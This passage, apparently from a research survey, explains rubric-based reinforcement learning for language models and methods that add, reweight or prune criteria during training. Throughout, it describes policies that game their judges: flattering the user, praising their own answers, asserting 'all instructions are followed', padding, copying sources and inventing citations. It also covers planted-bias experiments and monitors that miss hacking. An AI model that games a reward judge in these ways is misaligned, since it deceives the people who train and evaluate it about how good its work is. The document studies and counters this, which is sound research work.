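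The team also proposed a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares the policy with itself when it can see the rubric. The policy first writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ with the rubric $C$ in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds that same answer with the rubric and without it:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\ell_\theta(y \mid x, C) - \ell_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

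$\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token, and the formula is written here so that a smaller gap is better. If the policy has learned to satisfy the rubric, giving it the rubric should change little, so the gap should be small. Without the averaging over tokens, the gap would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

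The measure works well for judge error. In the weak-judge medical run, the training judge's score was highest at the last checkpoint, but the panel's score and this measure both peaked around step 250. A developer could have used the measure to stop there without running the panel. Across the four runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

It also has a sound basis for comparison. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model was shown the rubric and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but only when it was shown the criteria.

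Because of its design, however, the measure should miss what the rubric omits. This is an inference that Mahmoud and colleagues did not test directly. Suppose a policy invents a source in every answer and the rubric has no criterion about sources. Seeing the rubric gives the policy no reason to stop, so it invents sources with or without the rubric, and the gap can be zero. But the instructions also tell the policy to be careful and to stay truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood, so the measure may detect a little of what the rubric omits.

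The strong-judge runs fit this inference. In both, the gap kept closing until near the end of training, including in the medical run in which overall quality fell by about a point. A developer who used the gap to decide when to stop would have kept training.

### How far to trust a judge without a rubric

The rubric-free judges may simply prefer short answers. Conciseness ratings fell far more than any others, and the judges' instructions encouraged this preference. The judges had to rate conciseness separately and reserve the top mark for answers in which every sentence was useful. They were also told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They therefore had a general standard, although they had no rubric for the particular prompt.

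The scale also ties factual correctness to length, because it counts false claims. One or two earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. If a policy always gets one claim in ten wrong, an answer with 20 claims would contain two errors and earn about 5. An answer 2.8 times as long would contain five or six errors and earn about 1, although its reliability per claim would be the same. The longer answer may still be worse for a patient who might act on any one of those claims, but it might be more useful to a specialist who can spot the errors.

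The panel's preference for the base model is also worth taking seriously because it went against a known bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists a liking for long answers among the known biases of model judges, and a judge with this bias would tend to favour the trained model. However, the instructions may have been strong enough to reverse the bias.

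People would have to rate the answers to settle this. The team checked the judge's marks on individual criteria against experts' marks, but a judge that agrees with experts on those could still weigh brevity against completeness differently.

The study also ran each configuration only once, so its confidence intervals cover the choice of evaluation prompts but not chance variation between training runs. The decline appeared in all four runs, so its direction is unlikely to be due to luck, but its size could differ in a repeat. The experiments with larger policies used only the weak judge, so they provide little evidence about gaps. A 7-billion-parameter model makes more factual mistakes than today's leading models, so a stronger policy might add length with fewer false claims.

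### Praise for the user and for the answer

Developers have found other failures by reading answers with suspiciously high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks including creative and empathetic writing. In early runs, rewards rose sharply without a real improvement in the answers. The team collected the answers with abnormal rewards and looked for recurring patterns.

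The two patterns they describe are praise for the user's question ("This is a great question") and praise for the answer itself, such as a closing note that the response is comprehensive and well structured. In later training, a filter checked every answer for both kinds of praise, and any answer it flagged received a reward of zero.

Self-praise mainly exploits judge error. Calling an answer well structured does not improve its structure, so a perfect judge would give no credit for the remark, and training would do little to encourage it. But self-praise is also unwanted in itself, and before the filter no criterion penalized it, so even a stronger judge would not have marked it down.

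Opening praise is harder to classify. Under one of the team's rubrics, an answer should form a genuine, empathetic connection with the user, so a judge that mistakes stock flattery for such a connection misapplies the rubric. If the criterion required only a warm tone, even a perfect judge might have to credit the flattery. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a method for revising rubrics, distinguishes flawed criteria like this, which contain loopholes and need rewriting, from incomplete coverage, which calls for a new criterion.

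After adding the filter, Huang and colleagues could train for longer without the sudden jumps in reward, but their benchmark results don't show how much of the improvement came from the filter. The search method picks out answers whose reward is abnormal, so it can miss padding of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues found. That padding can spread through all the answers while the average reward climbs steadily, without making any one answer stand out.

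### Messages written to the judge

He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early in their experiments, the model began adding assurances such as "all instructions are followed", which caused the judge to wrongly pass the answer. The reward was 1 if the judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise, so one successful assurance could raise an answer's reward from 0 to 1.

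The judge initially agreed poorly with human raters, with an F1 score of 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on human judgements raised this to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper shows how training with each judge affected the policy, using a prompt that asks for a child's birthday invitation in the voice of a dragon, with only five exclamation marks.

The policy trained with the original judge wrote an invitation, added a muddled count of its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly until the text broke off. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote a single clean invitation, but it still used ten exclamation marks, which violated the instruction.

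He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric. These require the response to be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence to be complete. Because the reward is all or nothing, a response that fails either criterion earns no reward, and nobody has to work out how large a penalty would be enough.

In another example from the paper, a teacher asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the policy followed each joke with a note on which instructions it met, then kept revising the set until it was cut off. With them, it wrote five jokes and stopped.

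The assurances are judge errors, since claiming to follow an instruction is no evidence of having followed it. The broken-off ending is a failure the rubric didn't cover. Before the team added the second criterion, an answer could satisfy every listed instruction and still stop in the middle of a word, and even a perfect judge would have had no criterion for penalizing it. He and colleagues state that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and don't report how often the clutter appeared.

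Their rubrics had ordinary gaps as well. A fine-tuned model wrote the criteria used in training. When the team compared its rubrics with those of human experts on prompts it had not seen, the F1 score was 0.790, up from 0.639 before fine-tuning. F1 falls both when the model misses expert criteria and when it adds criteria the experts did not write. It does not measure faults that the experts also overlooked.

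*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when its answers lacked the derivation or explanation the user wanted. To measure this, the researchers searched for answers with phrases that claim correctness and had a second model regrade those answers. The second model had to quote supporting text for criteria about content and could not give credit for a claim alone.

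Regrading of this kind uses the original criteria and weights, so it can expose only judge errors. By step 600 of the same training run, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups, which can hide a gap in the rubric. Only other reward terms, such as a length penalty, could still separate the answers in those groups.

### A bias planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows when reward hacking began or which bias caused it. Wang and colleagues got around this by planting a known bias in the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other checks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus if it is present:

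$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the biased score and also tracked the unbiased one. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tested each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, for a total of eight runs.

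Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, with the biased score rising while the clean score fell or stalled. In the other two, blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare at the start of training. This fits the theory of weak optimization, in which a behaviour found in almost no answers barely changes in frequency.

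For each of the six, they defined the onset as roughly the first step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. They compared the onset with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that good answers were more likely than poor ones to have the feature.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
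|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy discovered a feature sooner if it was more closely associated with good answers. Six runs are a small sample, but the order is consistent with the covariance formula. Self-praise was associated with poor answers at first, so its bonus had to outweigh the lower score for everything else.

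Once hacking began, the feature usually spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format on VerInstruct, which spread more slowly, and a bigger bonus did not speed it up. When the researchers asked the untrained model to use that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The hacked models also did worse on the task itself. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score there from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. General benchmarks showed the damage less reliably. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share some of the biases that the trained model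 had learned to exploit. If so, evaluation without a rubric could miss the same failures.

They then tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from training logs alone. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and overall scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured how often the change occurred, and narrowed down the step at which it began.

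The agent detected the hacking in all six runs. With the better of two underlying models, its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed format, which spread so gradually that its onset was hard to define. Monitors that examined each step separately missed all three HealthBench runs, even when they could see the score. A blessing looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when most answers start to include one. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison gives no false-alarm rate.

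These results apply only partly to uncovered failures, because CHERRL directly rewards the policy for the planted feature, while a missing criterion adds no such reward. An agent reading the logs of the strong-judge medical run could easily notice that answers had nearly tripled in length, but it would need a standard of quality from outside the rubric to decide whether that was a fault.

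## How are new criteria drawn from the policy's own answers?

Most methods compare several answers to the same prompt and ask a language model which of their differences the rubric doesn't cover. Each difference can become a new criterion that counts towards the reward straight away. This works for faults that only some of the answers have, but tends to miss faults that they all share.

### From a pair of answers to a new criterion

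OnlineRubrics is the method that Rezaei and colleagues motivate with their bound on the gradient error. It starts from a human-written rubric and adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control policy writes eight more. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
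2. An extractor, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads one answer from each policy along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. It does this for all eight pairs.
3. The extractor gives each new criterion a positive whole-number weight that reflects its importance relative to the existing criteria.
4. A model merges criteria that overlap and combines their weights, without adding any of its own. About eight criteria remain.
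5. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marks the current policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The extractor is instructed to look for ways in which one answer is better than the other, and for signs of reward hacking, such as a switch of language that might confuse the judge. It must base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge.

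New criteria always have positive weights, so the extractor can't subtract points for a fault. It has to write a criterion that rewards the fault's absence, such as this one from one of the training runs, "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The published algorithm starts each step with an empty list of new criteria, so the extractor has to identify a fault again when the same prompt returns.

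### How much weight is enough?

In the earlier example, answers A to D have rubric scores of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7. C and D contain a false claim that should lower each score by 0.4. Suppose the existing criteria have positive weights that add up to 10, and the extractor adds a criterion for avoiding the claim. The table shows how the advantages change with the new criterion's weight.

| Answer | False claim? | No new criterion | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
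|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | −1.39 | −1.26 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| B | No | +0.28 | +0.63 | +1.00 | +1.39 |
| C | Yes | +1.39 | +1.26 | +1.00 | +0.28 |
| D | Yes | −0.28 | −0.63 | −1.00 | −1.39 |
| Sum for C and D | | +1.11 | +0.63 | 0 | −1.11 |

A weight of 4 gives the same advantages as the true scores, but with a weight of 1, training still favours the fault even though the rubric covers it. The extractor therefore has to choose a suitable weight as well as spot the fault, and no step in OnlineRubrics checks the weight.

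### New criteria for a chemistry prompt

One prompt asks for an economical way to make 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane from glyoxal, including the hazards. The human rubric has 20 criteria. By comparing the policy's answers with the initial model's, the extractor added 13 more, including these:

- The answer keeps to one language throughout (weight 3).
- It is concise and gives only the necessary steps and hazards (3).
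- It explains how to monitor each reaction (3).
- It describes how to isolate and purify the product (2).
- It covers safety and feasibility at a larger scale (2).
- It analyses the costs of reagents, yields and waste (3).

The first criterion shows the method's main strength, because a chemist writing a rubric in advance would be unlikely to think of forbidding a change of language. But most of the added criteria require more content, and only one requires brevity. Two others largely repeat human-written criteria about using glyoxal as the starting material and naming chemicals correctly, so an answer can earn credit twice for the same thing.

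The additions also weaken the existing penalties. The human rubric has 51 positive points, and the new criteria add 43. The 10-point deduction for proposing a geometrically impossible molecule was 20% of the available reward before the additions and is 11% after them.

### Results with OnlineRubrics

Rezaei and colleagues compared several sources of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, has a judge compare pairs of answers, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and its column shows results from the expert training.

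| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics + fixed requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics + criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
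| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The paper's text credits the 55.0 to the variant with the initial model as control, but its table gives that variant 54.0.

Human rubrics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length, as would be expected if the policy had mainly learned to write longer answers. OnlineRubrics added another 7.6 or 8.6 points to the win rate and 2.4 to 3.5 points to the length-controlled rate, so some of its advantage remained after the correction.

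The GPQA results are less convincing. The set has 198 questions, so the best improvement over human rubrics, 1.9 points, equals about four questions. The tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

The "fixed requirements" baseline adds the same general criteria to every prompt. It lowered the plain win rate but scored 30.3 on the length-controlled win rate, almost the same as one of the OnlineRubrics variants. A generic list can therefore provide much of the benefit on that measure, although OnlineRubrics did better on Arena-Hard and GPQA.

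In the "single answers" baseline, the extractor reads one answer at a time. The policy trained this way on expert prompts scored 40.9 on the human rubrics for held-out expert prompts, about the same as the OnlineRubrics variants (41.4 and 41.5). But on GPQA it scored at least four points lower than either variant, and lower than the untrained model.

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that models find useful criteria more easily by comparing two answers than by reading one. But in the single-answer condition, every answer came from the initial model, so the model extracting criteria never read the current policy's answers. Because the experiment changed both the number of answers and their source, it can't show how much of the benefit comes from comparison.

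OnlineRubrics also needs a capable outside model throughout training. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence among the main limits of such methods.

### Criteria from retrieved documents

The extractor in OnlineRubrics cannot look up whether a statement is true. In the limewater example, it might turn the incorrect claim that the test is specific to carbon dioxide into a criterion. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives its rubric generator documents to check claims against.

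Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER) trains a model for deep research, which means searching the web and scientific papers over several rounds and then writing a long report with citations. Before training, a program searches the web or scientific papers for each prompt, and a language model writes initial criteria from the results. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training.

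At each step, the policy produces eight rollouts per prompt. The generator, GPT-4.1, reads them all together, along with the documents each one retrieved and the existing criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria of two kinds:

- Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric does not yet mention. If one rollout finds an important study, the generator can reward answers that report it.
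- Negative criteria penalize active mistakes. The instructions give the example of confusing correlation with causation.

The judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A limit on the number of new criteria keeps the rubric short.

Retrieval makes the criteria more specific. An answer that invents benchmarks can satisfy a criterion such as "The response should discuss benchmarks", but not one that names the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues found that 22% of criteria written without search were specific in this sense, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training. A model with web access also checked the facts in these criteria, and scored those written without search 0.94 for factuality and those added during training 1.00. Claims it couldn't verify did not lower the score.

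Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying as an example of a fault that negative criteria can identify and suppress. The policy received a separate reward when its citations supported its claims. Copying a retrieved passage word for word is a safe way to get this reward, because a passage always supports itself, but a human reader would want the model to combine and explain its sources. The researchers don't report how often the policy copied passages or how much the copying declined.

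### DR Tulu's results

DR Tulu-8B, a model trained this way, began as Qwen3-8B. It was trained first on about 16,000 example research sessions and then with RLER for 4,000 steps. Its average score on four deep-research benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 during the RLER stage. OpenAI's Deep Research, a much more expensive commercial system, averaged 64.9.

Most of this improvement remained when Shao and colleagues used only the initial search-based criteria and added none during training. The average on three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower. The gap widened as training went on, which fits the idea that fixed criteria become less useful as the policy changes.

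Another run replaced the GPT models that judged answers and generated new criteria with Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu started. After 1,000 steps, this version averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT version and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. A stronger outside model therefore isn't essential for improvement. But no matching run used Qwen3-8B as judge with a fixed rubric, so we can't tell from the 4.4-point gain how good the new criteria were.

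A model that skipped the example sessions and went straight to reinforcement learning earned more training reward than DR Tulu but scored far lower on the benchmarks, though reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. Shao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark rubrics test other qualities, and that the policy may have learned the training judge's preferences. They add that when all of a weak model's answers are poor, the judge may choose between them based on superficial features.

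Adaptive rubrics also make rewards hard to compare between policies, even with a perfect judge, when the policies receive different new criteria and so are scored on different things.

### Clearer wording for existing criteria

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the policy's answers to revise existing criteria so that judges don't give credit for content an answer doesn't contain. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to return for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

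MetaRubric pairs each training prompt with a counterfactual version that changes one relevant fact, for example by raising a patient's age from 40 to 60. Each of the two prompts has its own rubric. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares all 16 as one group. Generic advice that ignores the patient's age should fail the criteria that depend on age.

After each stage of training, the method adjusts the weights. It groups criteria by importance and by how the changed fact affects them, then measures how often the policy fails each group. If $L_g$ is the failure rate for group $g$ and $\bar{L}$ is the average over all groups, the update is

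$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L}), \qquad w = \omega\, e^{\tau_g}$$

where $\omega$ is the original weight, $w$ the new one and $\eta$ the step size, 0.1 in the experiments. If the policy fails a group 60% of the time and the average is 40%, the group's weights rise by about 2%. Limits on these changes prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

The method also rewrites unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if a reviewer model confirms that the requirement is the same and the judge's marks move closer to reference marks on 20 held-out cases. However, GPT-5.4-mini serves as the judge, the reviewer and the source of the reference marks, so its errors can pass this check. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from 1,000 answers, the model still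 gave credit in 69.8% of the cases where it had done so before.

The next table compares MetaRubric with GRPO and with the best of three GRPO variants that don't adapt the rubric. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research abstracts. The HealthBench-Hard figures are for accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO | Best variant | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
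| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

The improvement on PubMedQA is 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO but only 0.2 to 1.8 over the best variant. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

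Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-4B from the start with the final version of the rubric. The model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below both the 13.0 it reached when the rubric changed during training and the 10.6 that GRPO reached with a fixed rubric. They suggest that a rubric has to match the policy's current errors, and that criteria emphasized late in training may be less useful at the beginning.

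MetaRubric's revisions mostly address judge error. They aren't allowed to add requirements, so the revised rubric doesn't cover faults that the original omitted. Two other parts of the reward can still penalize such faults. One limits the reward if the answer makes unsupported claims anywhere, and the other can halve it if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. Fan and Yoon kept the second part in every version they tested, so its effect is unknown.

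### One uncovered fault, tracked through training

None of these three papers measures the failures in its main training runs that no criterion covers. DR Tulu's four benchmarks all use rubrics, so they can miss whatever those rubrics omit. Fan and Yoon check whether the judge gives credit for content missing from the answer, which is a judge error rather than a gap in the rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between the trained and original models' answers without seeing a rubric. On general prompts, the trained model won 62.2% of the time after training on human rubrics, and 67.6% or 68.2% after OnlineRubrics. On expert prompts, it won 51.8% of the time after training on human rubrics, and 61.0% or 56.5% after OnlineRubrics. The judge could have noticed faults that the rubric missed, but a win rate doesn't show which faults became rarer. The judge's instructions also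 list depth and level of detail as strengths, which may favour longer answers.

The only direct count comes from a small experiment by Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper about systems that retrieve documents before answering. The starting rubric only required the answer to mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. With adaptive criteria, the generator began to penalize irrelevant code, and fewer answers included it than in a run with the fixed rubric.

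This shows that the mechanism can work, but the case was easy because the code stood out, only some of the answers had it, and the starting rubric covered almost nothing. A subtle factual error in a detailed medical answer would be a much harder test.

### Faults that the answers share

A comparison can reveal a fault only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. Suppose the fault appears in a share $p$ of the current policy's answers and a share $q$ of the control's. The chance that exactly one answer in a pair has the fault is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The last column of the table assumes eight independent pairs, as in OnlineRubrics.

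| Current policy | Control | One pair differs | At least one of eight differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 2% | 15% |
| 99% | 5% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A fault that appears in only 1% of each policy's answers also has a 15% chance of producing a difference. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the extractor must also notice the difference and treat it as a fault.

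The last row shows the advantage of using the initial model as the control, but finding a fault this late may not help much. If all the current policy's answers contain the fault, they all fail the new criterion, and GRPO can't learn from it because the answers don't differ on it. The extractor needs to find the fault while some answers still lack it. RLER's generator has instructions to leave out any criterion that applies equally to all the answers, which saves effort but also keeps shared faults out of the rubric.

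*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that even answers from different models can share a mistake. It revises rubrics for evaluating spreadsheet tasks and does not train a policy. Attempts from three model families led to 20 revisions that a single attempt had not. Reviewer agents audited 19 of these and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful revisions made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. OnlineRubrics compares versions of a single model, which probably share even more faults.

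Some methods add a further restriction, such as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), whose instructions allow a new criterion only if the existing rubric catches none of the visible failures and gives two answers identical marks. Answers B and C in the earlier example score 0.8 and 1.0, so the rubric already separates them. Their order is wrong because of the false claim, but this rule would not allow a new criterion penalizing that claim.

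### Slow drift

When the previous policy is the control, both answers come from nearly the same model, so a change that builds up over hundreds of steps may be invisible at each one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong judge, the average answer grew by about 3,700 characters over at least 450 steps. That is at most about eight characters per step, far too little to notice when comparing two answers. Comparing the last policy with the initial model would have made the growth obvious.

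The OnlineRubrics results weakly support this concern. The variant that used the initial model as control had a higher length-controlled win rate, 31.5 against 30.4, while the other variant had a higher plain win rate. Both differences are small.

Records from many steps could reveal such a trend. *AMARIS* (2026), for instance, updates rubrics from reports on training batches.

### What the extractor doesn't recognize

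When comparing two answers, the extractor may misclassify a fault in one as a strength, such as treating a confident false statement as a useful detail or extra length as thoroughness. A criterion based on that mistake would reward the fault, which is worse than leaving it uncovered. Retrieved documents reduce this risk for factual claims, but in RLER some of them come from the policy's own searches, so both the policy and the generator may lack the source that contradicts a claim.

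*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that rubrics that change during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced. This limit applies to good behaviour as well as faults. If no answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction, the extractor in OnlineRubrics may not add a criterion requiring a warning, even if o3-mini can identify the danger, because every new criterion must be based on something in one of the answers.

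## Which criteria are kept, dropped or rewritten during training?

A method that adds criteria during training also needs a rule for removing them. RLER, which Shao and colleagues used to train their deep-research model, deletes an added criterion as soon as all the sampled answers score the same on it. *AMARIS*, a system that keeps a record of earlier training steps, mostly changes the weight or wording of criteria and deletes few. In its experiments, most of the benefit seems to come from having a better final list, and much less from changing the list during training.

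### Why the list can't keep growing

RLER's generator writes up to five new criteria each time a prompt comes up. The main run made 14.5 passes over the training prompts, so without pruning a prompt could collect about 70 added criteria. The judge's instructions cover one criterion per call. With 32 prompts per step and eight answers to each, judging five added criteria per prompt takes 1,280 calls per step, and judging 70 would take 17,920.

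Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also cite the growing number of judge calls as a reason to check only some criteria. They choose the criteria with a statistical model that treats the marks as evidence about one underlying quality. A criterion that checks for a rare fault may fit such a model badly, because both good and poor answers usually pass it.

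The cost of a long rubric matters less if the judge marks all of it in one call. But each new criterion still reduces the share of the reward that the others control, as happened to the main penalty in the chemistry prompt.

### Eight answers and a criterion against copying

After scoring a group of answers, RLER calculates the standard deviation of the scores on each added criterion. It deletes criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the five with the highest standard deviations.

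Take a criterion that penalizes copying retrieved passages word for word. If a share $p$ of the answers copies, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

| Answers that copy, out of eight | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Deleted |
| 1 | 0.33 | Kept if it ranks in the top five |
| 2 | 0.43 | Kept if it ranks in the top five |
| 4 | 0.50 | Largest possible spread |
| 7 | 0.33 | Kept if it ranks in the top five |
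| 8 | 0 | Deleted |

The ranking does not depend on how serious a fault is. If one answer in eight invents a source, the criterion against inventing sources has a spread of 0.33. Five criteria about minor matters that split the answers two to six would rank above it and push it off the list.

The rule also makes RLER delete the criterion when all eight answers copy, even though the fault is then as common as it can be. It does the same when no answer copies, where the criterion may already have corrected the fault.

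### What deletion costs

Deleting a criterion on which all the answers agree costs nothing at that step. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 10 points in total and copying loses 2. Four answers earn 8 points from the positive criteria and four earn 6, and all eight copy. With the penalty they score 0.6 and 0.4, and without it 0.8 and 0.6. The advantages are +1 and −1 either way. In general, a constant $b$ added to every reward cancels:

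$$\frac{(r_i + b) - (\text{mean}(r) + b)}{\text{std}(r + b)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive criterion that every answer meets also raises the total weight in the denominator, which shrinks all the differences between scores by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor if the rubric is the only source of reward. RLER adds separate rewards for citations, searches and format, so a criterion that every answer meets slightly weakens the rubric relative to those rewards.

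Dropping the criterion causes a problem later if the model starts copying again. Training can favour copying once the criterion is gone, because copying still helps to earn the citation reward.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix shows that RLER has two protections against this. Pruning applies only to criteria added during training, so the initial search-based ones always stay. The generator also writes new criteria each time a prompt is reused, based on the current answers, and the judge scores those same answers with them. If some answers start copying again and the generator detects it, they are penalized in that same round.

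Neither protection is complete. The initial criteria predate the policy's first answers, so they are unlikely to forbid a trick it learns later. The generator also has to detect the fault a second time, while some answers still lack it.

A group of eight is also a small sample. If the policy still copies in 5% of its answers, the chance that none of the eight is copied is $0.95^8$, or 66%. RLER would then delete a criterion that was still needed. The last column shows the chance of three such groups in a row.

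| How often the policy copies | No copying in one group | No copying in three groups in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 29% |
| 10% | 43% | 8% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.5% |

Shao and colleagues don't report how often they had to restore a deleted criterion. But something similar happened in their main run with the citation reward, which is separate from the rubric. They switched it off after step 650 because it had levelled off and its many calls to outside models slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

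This had not shown up in a separate comparison from step 650 to step 1,300, where a run without the citation reward did as well on the four benchmarks as a run with it, averaging 61.2 against 60.6. That comparison covered only 650 steps, and a safeguard that seems unnecessary over that span can still matter over 2,700.

### Slower ways to retire a criterion

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waits longer before deleting a criterion. It trains search agents, which answer questions by looking things up over several rounds, and keeps one shared pool of criteria about how to search. If the answers in one group barely differ on a criterion, the system ignores that criterion's scores for the group but leaves the criterion in the pool. It removes the criterion only after several such groups in a row, or if high scores on it stop correlating with correct answers.

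The second test would catch a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. RLER's rule can't, because a useless criterion that splits the answers evenly still gets its top rank. But the second test needs a known correct answer for each question, which many rubric prompts lack.

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric keeps every criterion but lowers the weight of those the policy usually meets. An essential criterion can't fall below the starting weight of the next class down. At each step, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a new random selection of criteria, always keeping at least three. It scores all the answers in a group on the same criteria, since otherwise their scores would not be comparable.

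### A record of earlier edits

RLER stores criteria but not the reasons for them or what happened after it added them. *AMARIS* keeps that history and consults it before each edit:

1. GPT-OSS-120B reads every rollout together with the rubric and any reference answer. It reports signs of reward hacking, flaws in the rubric, and what the policy should learn next.
2. GPT-5.1 combines these reports into a summary of the whole batch.
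3. The system stores the reports and the summary in a database, along with a record of every edit.
4. It retrieves the last four summaries and runs about ten searches for older material, such as previous attempts to fix the same fault.
5. GPT-5.1 edits the rubric. It can create, reword, reweight, merge, split or delete criteria, except for a few fixed "anchor" criteria such as one for a correct final answer.

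Each edit to the criteria follows one of three strategies. Defensive edits close a loophole or penalize a fault. Curriculum edits raise the standard once the policy easily meets the current one. Maintenance edits tidy the list or leave it unchanged.

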